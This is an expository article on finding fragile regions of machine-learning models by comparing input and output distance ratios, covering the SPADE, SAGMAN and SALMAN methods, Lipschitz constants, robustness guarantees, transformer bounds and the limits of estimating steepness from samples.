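# Comparing input and output distances to find where a model is fragile

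## The idea: a model is suspect where it changes distances

A machine-learning model is fragile when a slight change to its input that should make no difference changes its output a great deal. Comparing distances is one proposed way to find the inputs where this is likely to happen. An analyst takes two inputs from a collection, measures the distance between them before and after the model processes them, and divides the second distance by the first. If the two inputs were close together before processing and are far apart afterwards, the analyst treats the region around them as suspect. Some versions of the method also flag distant inputs that the model has brought close together. A small group of researchers developed the method between 2021 and 2025, first for image classifiers and later for graph neural networks and language models.

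### Representations and distances

A trained model is a function that maps inputs to vectors, which are lists of numbers. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers) and returns ten numbers, one for each digit. Most models do this in layers, and each layer passes a new vector to the next. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as successive deformations of the space of inputs.

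An input's representation at a given layer is the vector the model assigns to it there. Comparing distances requires two representations of each input: the input representation, taken before the part of the model being tested, and the output representation, taken after it. This part may be the whole model, from raw pixels to final scores, or only some consecutive layers in the middle.

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each, so the analyst has to decide how to get one vector from many. The model can also cut the same word in several ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) takes the 1,000 most common English words, samples 50 ways of cutting each, and represents the whole word by the vector at its last token. It then scales every vector to length one and measures the straight-line distance between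 the vector for the standard cut and the vector for each sampled cut. Because the word stays the same, any distance comes from the cutting and from how the model handles it.

A distance is a metric if it meets three conditions: it is never negative and is zero only between a point and itself; it is the same in both directions; and a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance meets all three, and so does the number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes of a connected network. The distance in the tokenisation study is a metric on the rescaled vectors but not on the original ones, because two original vectors that differ only in length are at distance zero.

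### Fragility and inaccuracy

A model can be wrong without being fragile. A digit classifier that outputs "7" for every picture is wrong about nine times in ten, but changing the picture never changes its output.

The reverse case is more common in practice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Part of that drop comes from randomness in how the models generate answers and would appear even if the question stayed the same, so the figure is an imperfect measure of fragility.

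Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, removed that randomness by scoring models in a way that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. On 2,365 multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed by 16.6 points when the same two solved examples preceded every question. Llama's drop depended on formatting, which should not affect which answer is right, and disappeared when the examples were given as earlier turns of a chat.

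A perturbation is a small change to an input, and it may be random, natural or chosen by an attacker. How much of the input it alters does not determine whether it should affect the output. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that a long paraphrase may preserve the meaning of a text while a single negation reverses it. In its example, a model classifies a message as urgent, routine or unsure with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A paraphrase moves these to 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05, and a negation moves them to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The total-variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is 0.01 for the paraphrase and 0.65 for the negation. The large shift is the correct response to the negation and would be a sign of fragility only if the paraphrase had caused it.

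The best-known evidence of fragility comes from adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets them wrong. Some attacks compute a single step from the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes as each part of the input changes. Others take many small steps, and some find one perturbation that fools the model on many inputs. The problem is old, but *T-VSS* (2026) still describes vision-language models, which handle images and text together, as highly vulnerable.

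### The distance ratio

For two inputs $p$ and $q$, let $d_X(p,q)$ be the distance between their input representations and $d_Y(p,q)$ the distance between their output representations. The distance ratio is

$$\gamma(p,q) = \frac{d_Y(p,q)}{d_X(p,q)}.$$

*SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) introduced this ratio as a test of robustness and called it "distance mapping distortion", or DMD. A large ratio is an expansion and a small one is a collapse.

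Suppose a model takes one number and returns one number, and that it sends 0 to 0, 0.1 to 2.0, and 1.0 to 2.2. Three inputs make three pairs:

| Pair of inputs | Input distance | Output distance | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | about 0.22 |
| 0 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The model expands the first pair and collapses the second. The third pair looks unremarkable, although the interval between its two points contains both of those pairs. The input 0.1 belongs to both extreme pairs, so a fragility score can pick it out. This score combines the ratios between a sample and its neighbours into a single number.

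The ratios 20 and 0.22 mean little on their own because they depend on the scale of the model's outputs. If every output were ten times larger, the ratios would be 200, 2.2 and 22, and the collapsed pair would no longer have a ratio below one. The pairs can still be compared, because their ratios all change by the same factor. *Analytic Manifold Learning* (2020), a study of representations for control tasks, had already used the logarithm of the same ratio for this reason. If the logarithms vary little from pair to pair, the map preserves the geometry of its inputs up to overall scale. In the toy case they are about 3.0, −1.5 and 0.8, which is a wide spread. Multiplying every output by ten adds about 2.3 to each logarithm and leaves the spread unchanged.

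Logarithms also add up along a chain of functions. If the first half of a model stretches the distance between two points by a factor of 4 and the second half stretches it by 5, the whole model stretches it by 20, and log 20 is log 4 plus log 5. An analyst can then find which layers produce an expansion, provided the same distance measure is used at the end of one part and the start of the next.

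Dividing by input distance can change which perturbations look worst. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) uses similar reasoning to call CLIP's text encoders brittle. CLIP is a family of models that place text and images in a shared vector space so that a written query can retrieve pictures. Trivial edits to the query, such as a change of case or punctuation, disturbed the search rankings most relative to the tiny distance they moved the query's vector, though other edits disturbed the rankings more in absolute terms.

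### From image classifiers to language models

SPADE, introduced in 2021, evaluates image classifiers by looking for pairs of nearby inputs that the model maps to very distant outputs. It treats such a pair as a sign that a small perturbation could have a large effect. It also gives the whole model a score, which the paper relates to the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K such that the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between their inputs.

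In *SAGMAN*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. They also used a broader notion of stability, which includes both resistance to attacks and consistent performance under the ordinary variation in real data. A node in a graph has no ready-made input vector that captures both its features and its links, so they built one by joining the node's features to a set of numbers that describe its position in the graph.

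*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the ratio to language models ranging from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama3-8B. Text posed a new difficulty because tokens are discrete, so replacing one word with a synonym can change the raw token data far more than it changes the meaning. *SALMAN* therefore compares vectors from the model's first and last layers instead of using the raw text. Wuxinlin Cheng and Zhuo Feng, of the Stevens Institute of Technology, co-wrote all three papers.

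| Method | Models | Input representation | Output representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE (2021) | Image classifiers | Raw pixels: 784 numbers for a digit, 3,072 for a small colour photograph | The ten scores just before the model converts them to probabilities |
| SAGMAN (2024) | Graph neural networks | Node features joined to the node's position in the graph | The class probabilities |
| SALMAN (2025) | Language models | Attention outputs of the first layer, pooled into one vector per text | Attention outputs of the last layer, pooled in the same way |

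In the SAGMAN paper, a small ratio implies that the model is stable in that region. The later SALMAN paper treats a very small ratio as a second kind of poor robustness, because the model may be mapping distant inputs to overly similar outputs. Its fragility score rises both when the model shrinks distances and when it expands them.

Other researchers have tried to train models to preserve distances. *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness* (2022) adds a term to the training objective that makes the network keep the distances between neighbouring inputs in its output layer. This method keeps examples of the same class as far apart as they were in the data, whereas many training methods pull them together.

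### The appeal of a test without attacks or weights

In 2021 the usual way to measure robustness was to attack the model and record how often the attack succeeded, or how large a perturbation it needed. Cheng and colleagues objected that these measurements depend on the strength of the attack as well as the robustness of the network, so a model may survive only because the attack was weak.

The main alternative to using specific attacks was the CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. It estimates the smallest perturbation that could turn an input into an adversarial example. Computing it requires the model's weights, and it is slow because the analyst must calculate many gradients around each input. SPADE needs only the input and output vectors, so the analyst runs each sample through the model once and computes everything else from those vectors.

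Saving labour became a more important argument for the method with language models. Swapping words or characters is often enough to expose a weakness in a small model, but large models cope with many such edits, so testers have to design elaborate prompts for them. Ranking samples by distance ratio was meant to show testers where to begin, using the same procedure for small and large models. SALMAN depends somewhat more on the model's internals than SPADE does. It doesn't use the weights, but it needs the attention outputs of two layers, so someone who receives only text from a commercial service cannot compute it for that model.

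### The argument in four premises

The inference from "the model changes distances here" to "the model is fragile here" has four premises.

1. *Ratios between sampled inputs reveal the model's sensitivity near those inputs.* The analyst measures pairs of samples that happen to be in the collection, while fragility concerns what happens to a single sample when it changes slightly. Cheng and colleagues connect the two by treating the ratio as a stand-in for the model's gradient when the distance between the inputs approaches zero.

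2. *A large change of distance is a fault, and not what the task requires.* In the toy case, the ratio of 20 counts against the model only if 0 and 0.1 ought to receive similar outputs.

3. *The distances measure something that matters.* A short distance between two images in pixels, or between two texts in pooled attention vectors, has to mean that the inputs are alike in the respects relevant to the task. The output distance has to reflect a difference that someone relying on the model would care about.

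4. *Samples with extreme ratios are the ones whose outputs shift or go wrong under perturbation.* Experiments can check this one directly. For SALMAN, Cheng and colleagues took the 1% of samples with the highest fragility scores and the 1% with the lowest, deleted, inserted and swapped pieces of text in both groups to the same extent, and compared how far the outputs moved.

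## Lipschitz continuity and smoothness

A distance ratio describes one pair of inputs. A model's Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio over all the pairs it could receive. If this constant is small, small perturbations provably cannot change the model's answer. This guarantee is the theoretical basis for treating expansions as a warning.

### The largest distance ratio

A model is Lipschitz continuous if some number $K$ satisfies

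$$d_Y(p,q) \le K\, d_X(p,q) \quad \text{for all inputs } p \text{ and } q.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest such $K$. Dividing both sides by $d_X(p,q)$ shows that $K$ must be at least as large as every distance ratio. The smallest number with that property is the supremum of the ratios, which is their maximum or, if no pair attains a maximum, the limit they approach from below:

$$L = \sup_{p \neq q} \gamma(p,q).$$

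Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, define the constant as the supremum of the ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct inputs. A toy model that sends 0 to 0 and 0.1 to 2.0 has a ratio of 20 for that pair, so its constant is at least 20, whatever it does on other inputs. In general, sampled pairs give only a lower bound on the constant.

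A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of possible inputs, while a local constant holds only for pairs inside one region, such as all images within a certain distance of a given photograph. The function $x^2$ has constant 2 between 0 and 1, constant 200 between 0 and 100, and no finite constant on the whole line.

For a differentiable model there is a second way to reach the same number. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives at $x$: each entry gives the rate at which one output changes with one input. Its norm $\|J(x)\|_2$ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. On a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance equals the largest Jacobian norm:

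$$L = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_2.$$

The constant cannot be smaller than this, because a tiny step from $x$ in the direction that $J(x)$ stretches most produces a ratio as close to $\|J(x)\|_2$ as one likes. It cannot be larger either. The change in output between $p$ and $q$ is the sum of the changes along the segment that joins them,

$$f(q) - f(p) = \int_0^1 J\big(p + t(q-p)\big)(q-p)\,dt,$$

and no part of the segment contributes more than its own length times the largest Jacobian norm.

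The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) makes a convex input domain a condition of this equality. Suppose inputs lie only between 0 and 1 or between 1.1 and 2, and a model returns 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. Its derivative is zero at every input, yet the ratio of output distance to input distance between 1 and 1.1 is 10. A classifier can behave similarly, flat within each cluster of data and steep in the gap between clusters. Comparing distances across the gap would reveal the steep part, which gradients taken at the data points would miss.

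### Bi-Lipschitz maps

A Lipschitz constant limits expansion but allows any amount of collapse. A model that gives every input the same output has constant zero. A bi-Lipschitz map has a bound on each side, with $\ell$ greater than zero:

$$\ell\, d_X(p,q) \le d_Y(p,q) \le L\, d_X(p,q).$$

Every distance ratio then lies between $\ell$ and $L$, so the logarithms of any two ratios differ by at most $\log(L/\ell)$. If both bounds equal 1, the map is an isometry, meaning it preserves all distances.

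Residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$, are bi-Lipschitz whenever $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1. The correction can change the distance between two points by at most a fraction $c$ of that distance, so the ratio of output distance to input distance stays between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Luo and colleagues describe networks that use this condition to make each layer invertible. The bounds widen quickly with depth. For $c = 0.5$, they are 0.5 and 1.5 for one layer, but about 0.001 and 58 for ten.

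A continuous classifier that turns 784 pixels into ten scores cannot be bi-Lipschitz on the space of all images, because with so few outputs it must give some different images identical scores. Whether this is harmful depends on the task.

### The robustness guarantee

A classifier $f$ gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. Let $c$ be that class for an input $x$, let $m$ be its lead over the runner-up, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the map from inputs to scores, using Euclidean distance for both. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$, the difference $f_c - f_j$ has to fall by at least $m$ for another class $j$ to overtake $c$.

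This difference is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $c$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The length of that second vector is $\sqrt{2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so the difference changes by at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

If $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$, this amount is smaller than $m$ and the answer stays the same.

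If $m = 2$ and $L = 10$, the safe distance is $2/(10\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.14. The smallest change in the scores that closes a lead of 2 lowers the top score by 1 and raises a rival's by 1. That moves the score vector by about 1.41, which requires moving the input by at least a tenth as much. On a 784-pixel picture with brightness between 0 and 1, an input distance of 0.14 is equivalent to changing one pixel by 0.14 or every pixel by about 0.005, which is slightly more than one step on the usual 256-level grey scale.

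Luo and colleagues prove a version for other ways of measuring the size of a perturbation. If size is the largest change to any single pixel, the safe distance is $m/(2L)$, with $L$ measured in the same way. The guarantee also holds with a local constant that covers the whole ball of perturbations. In either case, $L$ must be a true upper bound. The CLEVER score estimates a local constant from sampled gradients, so they do not count it as a formal certificate.

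Some experimental evidence agrees with the theory. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on unaltered images. One had an upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant, and the other had an upper bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 attacked test images, the classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. The two also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

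### Why a large constant does not prove fragility

A Lipschitz constant that is small relative to the lead rules out fragility near an input, but if the constant is large, the model may or may not be fragile there.

Like any distance ratio, the Lipschitz constant $L$ depends on scale, so it means little until one compares it with the top score's lead over the runner-up. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both $L$ and the lead by 1,000, so the safe distance stays the same and no answer changes.

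The steep direction may also be irrelevant to the decision. For example, a classifier might take one number $x$ and give two classes the scores $1000x + 1$ and $1000x$. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1,414, and the formula guarantees safety only up to a distance of 0.0005. Yet the first class leads by 1 at every input, so no perturbation changes the answer.

Finally, a supremum reflects the worst pair of inputs in the region. Those inputs may be unlike anything the model will ever receive, or they may lie on opposite sides of a boundary where the answer should change.

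### Three properties called "smooth"

People sometimes call a model smooth when it has a small Lipschitz constant. In optimisation, the word usually means that the gradient changes slowly, so for some modest $\beta$, the gradients at any two points $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between them. A model can have either property without the other.

| Function on the whole line | Lipschitz constant | Behaviour of the gradient |
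|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of $x$ | 1 | Jumps from −1 to 1 at zero |
| $x^2$ | No finite constant | Changes at a steady rate of 2 |
| $1000x$ | 1,000 | Never changes |

In work on graphs, a function is smooth if it varies little between connected nodes. The usual measure is a sum of squared differences across edges,

$$\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the value at node $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$.

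A function can have a low sum and still be very steep across one edge. For example, 1,000 nodes might lie in a row, 0.001 apart, with each joined to the next by an edge of weight 1. A function that is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second has a sum of 1, because only one edge contributes, but its distance ratio across that edge is 1,000. A function that alternates between 0 and 0.1 from node to node has a sum of about 10 and no ratio above 100. The first function is therefore about ten times smoother by the graph measure but ten times less smooth by the Lipschitz constant. An analyst looking for a few fragile inputs cares about the steep edge, which a total over the whole graph can easily hide.

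### The modulus of continuity

A single constant applies the same rate of change at every distance. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, argue that this is often too coarse, and they measure robustness with the modulus of continuity instead. For each distance $t$, the modulus gives the largest output change between any two inputs at most $t$ apart:

$$\omega(t) = \sup_{d_X(p,q)\, \le\, t} d_Y(p,q).$$

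The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of $\omega(t)/t$, so it can be computed from the modulus $\omega$, which also shows the distances at which the model is steep. The constant can mislead, for example, for tanh (an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1) on the interval from −100 to 100, and for the square root between 0 and 1.

| Input distance | Largest output change, tanh | Largest output change, square root |
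|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | (outside the interval) |

The Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1. This describes tanh well at short distances, but for inputs 100 apart it allows an output change of 100, although the outputs never differ by more than 2. The square root has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its largest ratio of output distance to input distance is 10 for inputs 0.01 apart, 100 for inputs 0.0001 apart, and grows without limit as the distance shrinks. The constant alone would make the function look infinitely fragile, even though inputs 0.0001 apart never differ by more than 0.01 in output.

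Dölz and colleagues also compute the modulus of the training data. If each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, two different labels are always $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The modulus of the labels is therefore zero up to the smallest distance between two examples of different classes, and $\sqrt{2}$ from there on. If that smallest distance is 0.1, any classifier that reproduces the labels exactly needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 14, so steepness up to that level comes from the data.

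Another response to the weakness of a worst-case constant is to take an average. In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) divide the change in a model's loss (its error on the task) by the distance between two inputs in a hidden layer, and average this ratio over the data. An unusual input then has little influence on the result. However, the guarantee is weaker because it holds only with some probability over the data, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for unusual inputs.

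### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Finding the Lipschitz constant of a real network is a hard search problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian is the product of the two weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between them, whose entries are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian over all achievable on-off patterns. A hundred units allow up to $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

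Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for these two-layer networks, because a fast method would also solve a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that, for three-layer networks, approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard.

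Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is hard in general, but integer programming can do it for small networks. For larger ones, researchers compute upper bounds from the weights. The constant of a linear layer is the norm of its weight matrix, meaning the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. A ReLU layer has constant at most 1, and the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of their constants. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices therefore gives an upper bound with little computation.

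The product of the layers' norms is usually a loose bound because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the bound is 100, but together they multiply every vector by 10. Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap on a ten-layer network with only two inputs, small enough for a grid search to estimate the Lipschitz constant. The search gave about 17, while the product of norms was 19,248. Their method, which accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring layers, reduced the bound to 2,463. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and their method gave about 5 million.

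Dölz and colleagues found a more extreme case among networks they trained to predict Californian house prices. One 20-layer network had learned almost nothing and returned nearly the same output for every house. The largest slope they could find in the data was below $10^{-7}$, but the product of the network's layer norms was $10^{18}$.

### Upper bounds for transformers

A transformer's self-attention layer applies a linear map to every token's vector, then replaces each vector with a weighted average of the results. The weights depend on dot products between the tokens. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

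To see why, suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, $s$ and $-s$, and all the learned weights are 1. The token at 0 has a dot product of zero with every token, so it averages them equally and its output is 0. If it moves slightly towards $s$, it gives more weight to $s$ and less to $-s$. The further apart those two tokens are, the more the average moves. The output's rate of change at 0 is $(1 + 2s^2)/3$, which is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, and grows without limit as $s$ increases.

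Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that uses squared distances in place of dot products. Its Lipschitz constant is finite over all inputs of a given length, although their bound on it grows with the number of tokens. The alternative is to keep ordinary attention and restrict its inputs to a bounded region, where the constant is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a model can receive only finitely many inputs. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the finite bound to the rest of the architecture. Normalisation layers divide a vector by its spread and would have no finite constant if the divisor could reach zero, so programmers add a small number $\varepsilon$ to keep it positive.

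Finite bounds can still be enormous. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.00001, a common setting, a normalisation layer can stretch distances by a factor of about 316, and multiplying that factor across 24 such layers gives $10^{60}$. For attention, Luo and colleagues report a bound by Castin and colleagues that grows with the square of the token vectors' length and the square root of the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens of length at most 10 and weight matrices of norm 1, this bound is about 11,000 for a single attention head. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives a simpler formula for a whole attention layer, which grows with the cube of the token vectors' width.

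A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues, also in the review, depends on how tokens distribute their attention on a particular input. The factor multiplying the squared input size is zero when every token attends to just one token, small when attention spreads evenly over many, and largest when a token splits its attention equally between two. Because such a bound can differ from one text to the next, it is more informative about individual inputs than a global constant is.

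Other researchers build or train transformers to have small Lipschitz constants. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs them from layers that never expand distances on a bounded region. Newhouse and colleagues constrained the weight matrices throughout training in models of up to 145 million parameters. When they kept the bound on the constant below 10, their largest model predicted the next token of internet text with 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

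The model with that bound shows no sign of instability on ordinary text. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case. This evidence is indirect, because a model can have small activations and still give quite different outputs for two similar texts.

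## What ratios between sampled inputs can and cannot show

The method's first premise is that ratios between sampled inputs show how sensitive a model is near those inputs. But a sample can miss the steep parts of a model entirely, and noise and rounding can make a model look steep where it is not.

### The largest sampled ratio is a lower bound

Let $S$ be a sample of inputs from a domain $X$, and let $S'$ contain $S$ and some further inputs. Every pair in $S$ is also in $S'$, and every pair in $S'$ is also in $X$, so

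$$\max_{p \neq q \,\in\, S} \gamma(p,q) \;\le\; \max_{p \neq q \,\in\, S'} \gamma(p,q) \;\le\; \sup_{p \neq q \,\in\, X} \gamma(p,q) = L.$$

The largest sampled ratio never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant $L$, and adding samples can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

The shortfall can be as large as $L$ itself. Suppose a model takes one number between 0 and 1 and returns 0 everywhere except between 0.04 and 0.06, where its output rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.05 and falls in a straight line back to 0. Sampling at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 gives eleven outputs of 0, so the ratios for all 55 pairs are 0. But $L$ is 100, because the output rises by 1 over a distance of 0.01. Samples 0.01 apart would give at least one ratio of 50 or more, wherever the grid started.

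*On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) traces most estimators that use only a function's values to one that Strongin published in 1973. Strongin's estimator multiplies the largest sampled ratio by a safety factor. This helps when the sampled ratios reflect some of the function's steepness, but in the bump example the largest sampled ratio is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the factor.

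Statistics can improve on this only a little. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that estimating an upper bound on the constant requires sampling every possible input. A sample can still give a lower confidence bound, which is a number that stays below the true constant with a chosen probability. Choosing a low probability makes the number more likely to exceed the constant, so it can serve as a rough upper bound. The paper proves that the lower confidence bound converges as data accumulate, but this is of little use with only eleven samples.

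A guarantee for a finite sample needs information about how common steep pairs are. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, let $\Gamma$ be the probability that two random inputs have a ratio above a given level. An even number $t$ of random samples contains $t/2$ independent pairs, so the chance that no sampled ratio exceeds the level is at most $(1-\Gamma)^{t/2}$. If one random pair in 100 exceeds it, the chance that 1,000 samples contain no such pair is below 1%. But the analyst doesn't know $\Gamma$, which can be smaller than this. For the bump, fewer than one random pair in 600 has a ratio above 50.

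Malherbe and Vayatis also remark that the spiky functions behind such worst cases are of little practical interest. That is fair for many engineering problems but less reassuring for classifiers, because adversarial examples show that a trained network's output can change within a very short distance of an ordinary input.

### Near-duplicates make ratios explode

When two inputs are almost identical, the ratio's denominator is tiny, so small errors in the outputs can account for most of the ratio. Suppose a model's slope never exceeds 1, but each recorded output has a random error of up to 0.01. Two inputs 0.0001 apart should have outputs at most 0.0001 apart, but their recorded outputs can differ by as much as 0.0201, which gives a ratio of 201. For two inputs at distance 1, the same errors can raise the ratio only to 1.02.

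Huang warns that estimators based on the largest slope can give extremely large values when the data are noisy. A deterministic model has no random error, but it still rounds its numbers. In the 16-bit format that many models use, consecutive numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. If two inputs 0.00001 apart fall on either side of a rounding threshold, their outputs differ by about 0.001, and the ratio is about 100. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that rounding makes every non-constant function on a digital computer change in jumps, so strictly speaking none of them is Lipschitz continuous.

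If the error in each output is at most $e$, the analyst can subtract $2e$ from every output distance before dividing. The corrected ratio never exceeds the true one, so the largest corrected ratio is again a lower bound. In the example with an error of 0.01, the correction reduces the ratio from 201 to 1. Huang's method, LCLS, deals with noise by dividing the input space into cells and fitting each by least squares, so that errors partly cancel. Its running time is proportional to the number of samples, whereas comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number.

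### Minimum distances, percentiles and averages

Analysts who want a score for each input have simpler ways to limit the damage from near-duplicates, but all of them can hide real fragility. The following three inputs each have ten neighbours:

| Input | Ratios to its neighbours | Maximum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep in one direction | One of 100, nine of 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Moderately steep in all directions | Ten of 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
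| Flat, with a near-duplicate and a rounding error | One of 1,000, nine of 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 1 |

Ranking by either the maximum or the mean ratio puts the harmless input first, as the most fragile. The mean does so because one extremely large ratio is enough to dominate an average of ten. It also ranks the input with one very steep direction slightly below the one that is moderately steep in every direction, although an attacker needs only one direction. Using the median keeps the harmless input from ranking first, but makes the input with one steep direction look flat.

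Ignoring all pairs closer than some minimum distance $\tau$ removes the false alarm without affecting the other two inputs, provided their neighbours are further away than $\tau$. It also limits the effect of output errors of size $e$ to $2e/\tau$. However, the analyst then learns nothing about steepness at distances below $\tau$, where the smallest perturbations lie.

A percentile over the whole sample stabilizes as the sample grows, while the maximum keeps rising, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable. However, 10,000 inputs make about 50 million pairs, and the 99th percentile does not reflect how large the top 500,000 ratios are. Each input belongs to only 9,999 pairs, so fifty inputs could have extreme ratios with every other input in the sample without affecting the percentile.

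### The discrete modulus of continuity

Another solution is to keep the distances instead of reducing everything to one ratio. Dölz and colleagues estimate the modulus of continuity $\omega(t)$, the largest output change at distances up to $t$, from $N$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$. They call the estimate the discrete modulus of continuity:

$$\omega_N(t) = \max\big\{\, d_Y\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big) \;:\; d_X(x_i, x_j) \le t \,\big\}.$$

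The largest value of $\omega_N(t)/t$ is the largest sampled ratio, so the curve contains the usual estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The curve also lets an analyst see when a large ratio between near-duplicates comes from a negligible output change. For example, a rounding error that produces a ratio of 100 appears on the curve as an output change of only 0.001 at a distance of 0.00001.

Like the largest ratio, $\omega_N(t)$ never exceeds the true value and never falls when the sample grows. Dölz and colleagues also limit how far below the truth it can be. If every point of the domain is within $r/2$ of a sample, then for every distance $t \ge r$,

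$$0 \le \omega(t) - \omega_N(t) \le 3\,\omega(r).$$

The estimate is too low by at most three times $\omega(r)$, the largest change the function can make over a distance $r$. Replacing each input in the pair with the largest output change, among pairs at most $t-r$ apart, with its nearest sample gives two samples at most $t$ apart. Each replacement changes the output by at most $\omega(r)$. The third $\omega(r)$ bounds the difference between $\omega(t-r)$ and $\omega(t)$.

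With samples 0.1 apart, $r$ is 0.1. For the function with the bump, $\omega(0.1)$ is 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 3, when it is actually 1. The bound is correct but useless for this function, and an analyst could not calculate it without already knowing how steep the function is.

A second theorem covers ratios. Let $\rho$ be a weight that does not decrease with distance, and let $|f|_\rho$ be the supremum of $\nu(t) = \omega(t)/\rho(t)$. Choosing $\rho(t) = t$ gives the Lipschitz constant. If $|f|_{\rho,N}$ is the estimate from the sample and $q_N$ is the smallest distance between two different samples, then

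$$0 \le |f|_\rho - |f|_{\rho,N} \le \sup_{|s-t| \le 2r} |\nu(s) - \nu(t)| + \frac{4\,\omega(r)}{\rho(q_N)}.$$

The error is at most the variation of $\nu$ over a distance of $2r$, plus four times the largest output change over a distance $r$, divided by the weight at the smallest separation. If the function is $x^\alpha$ between 0 and 1 with $\alpha \le 1$, the weight is $t^\beta$ with $\beta < \alpha$, and the samples are evenly spread, the bound shrinks in proportion to $r^{\alpha-\beta}$.

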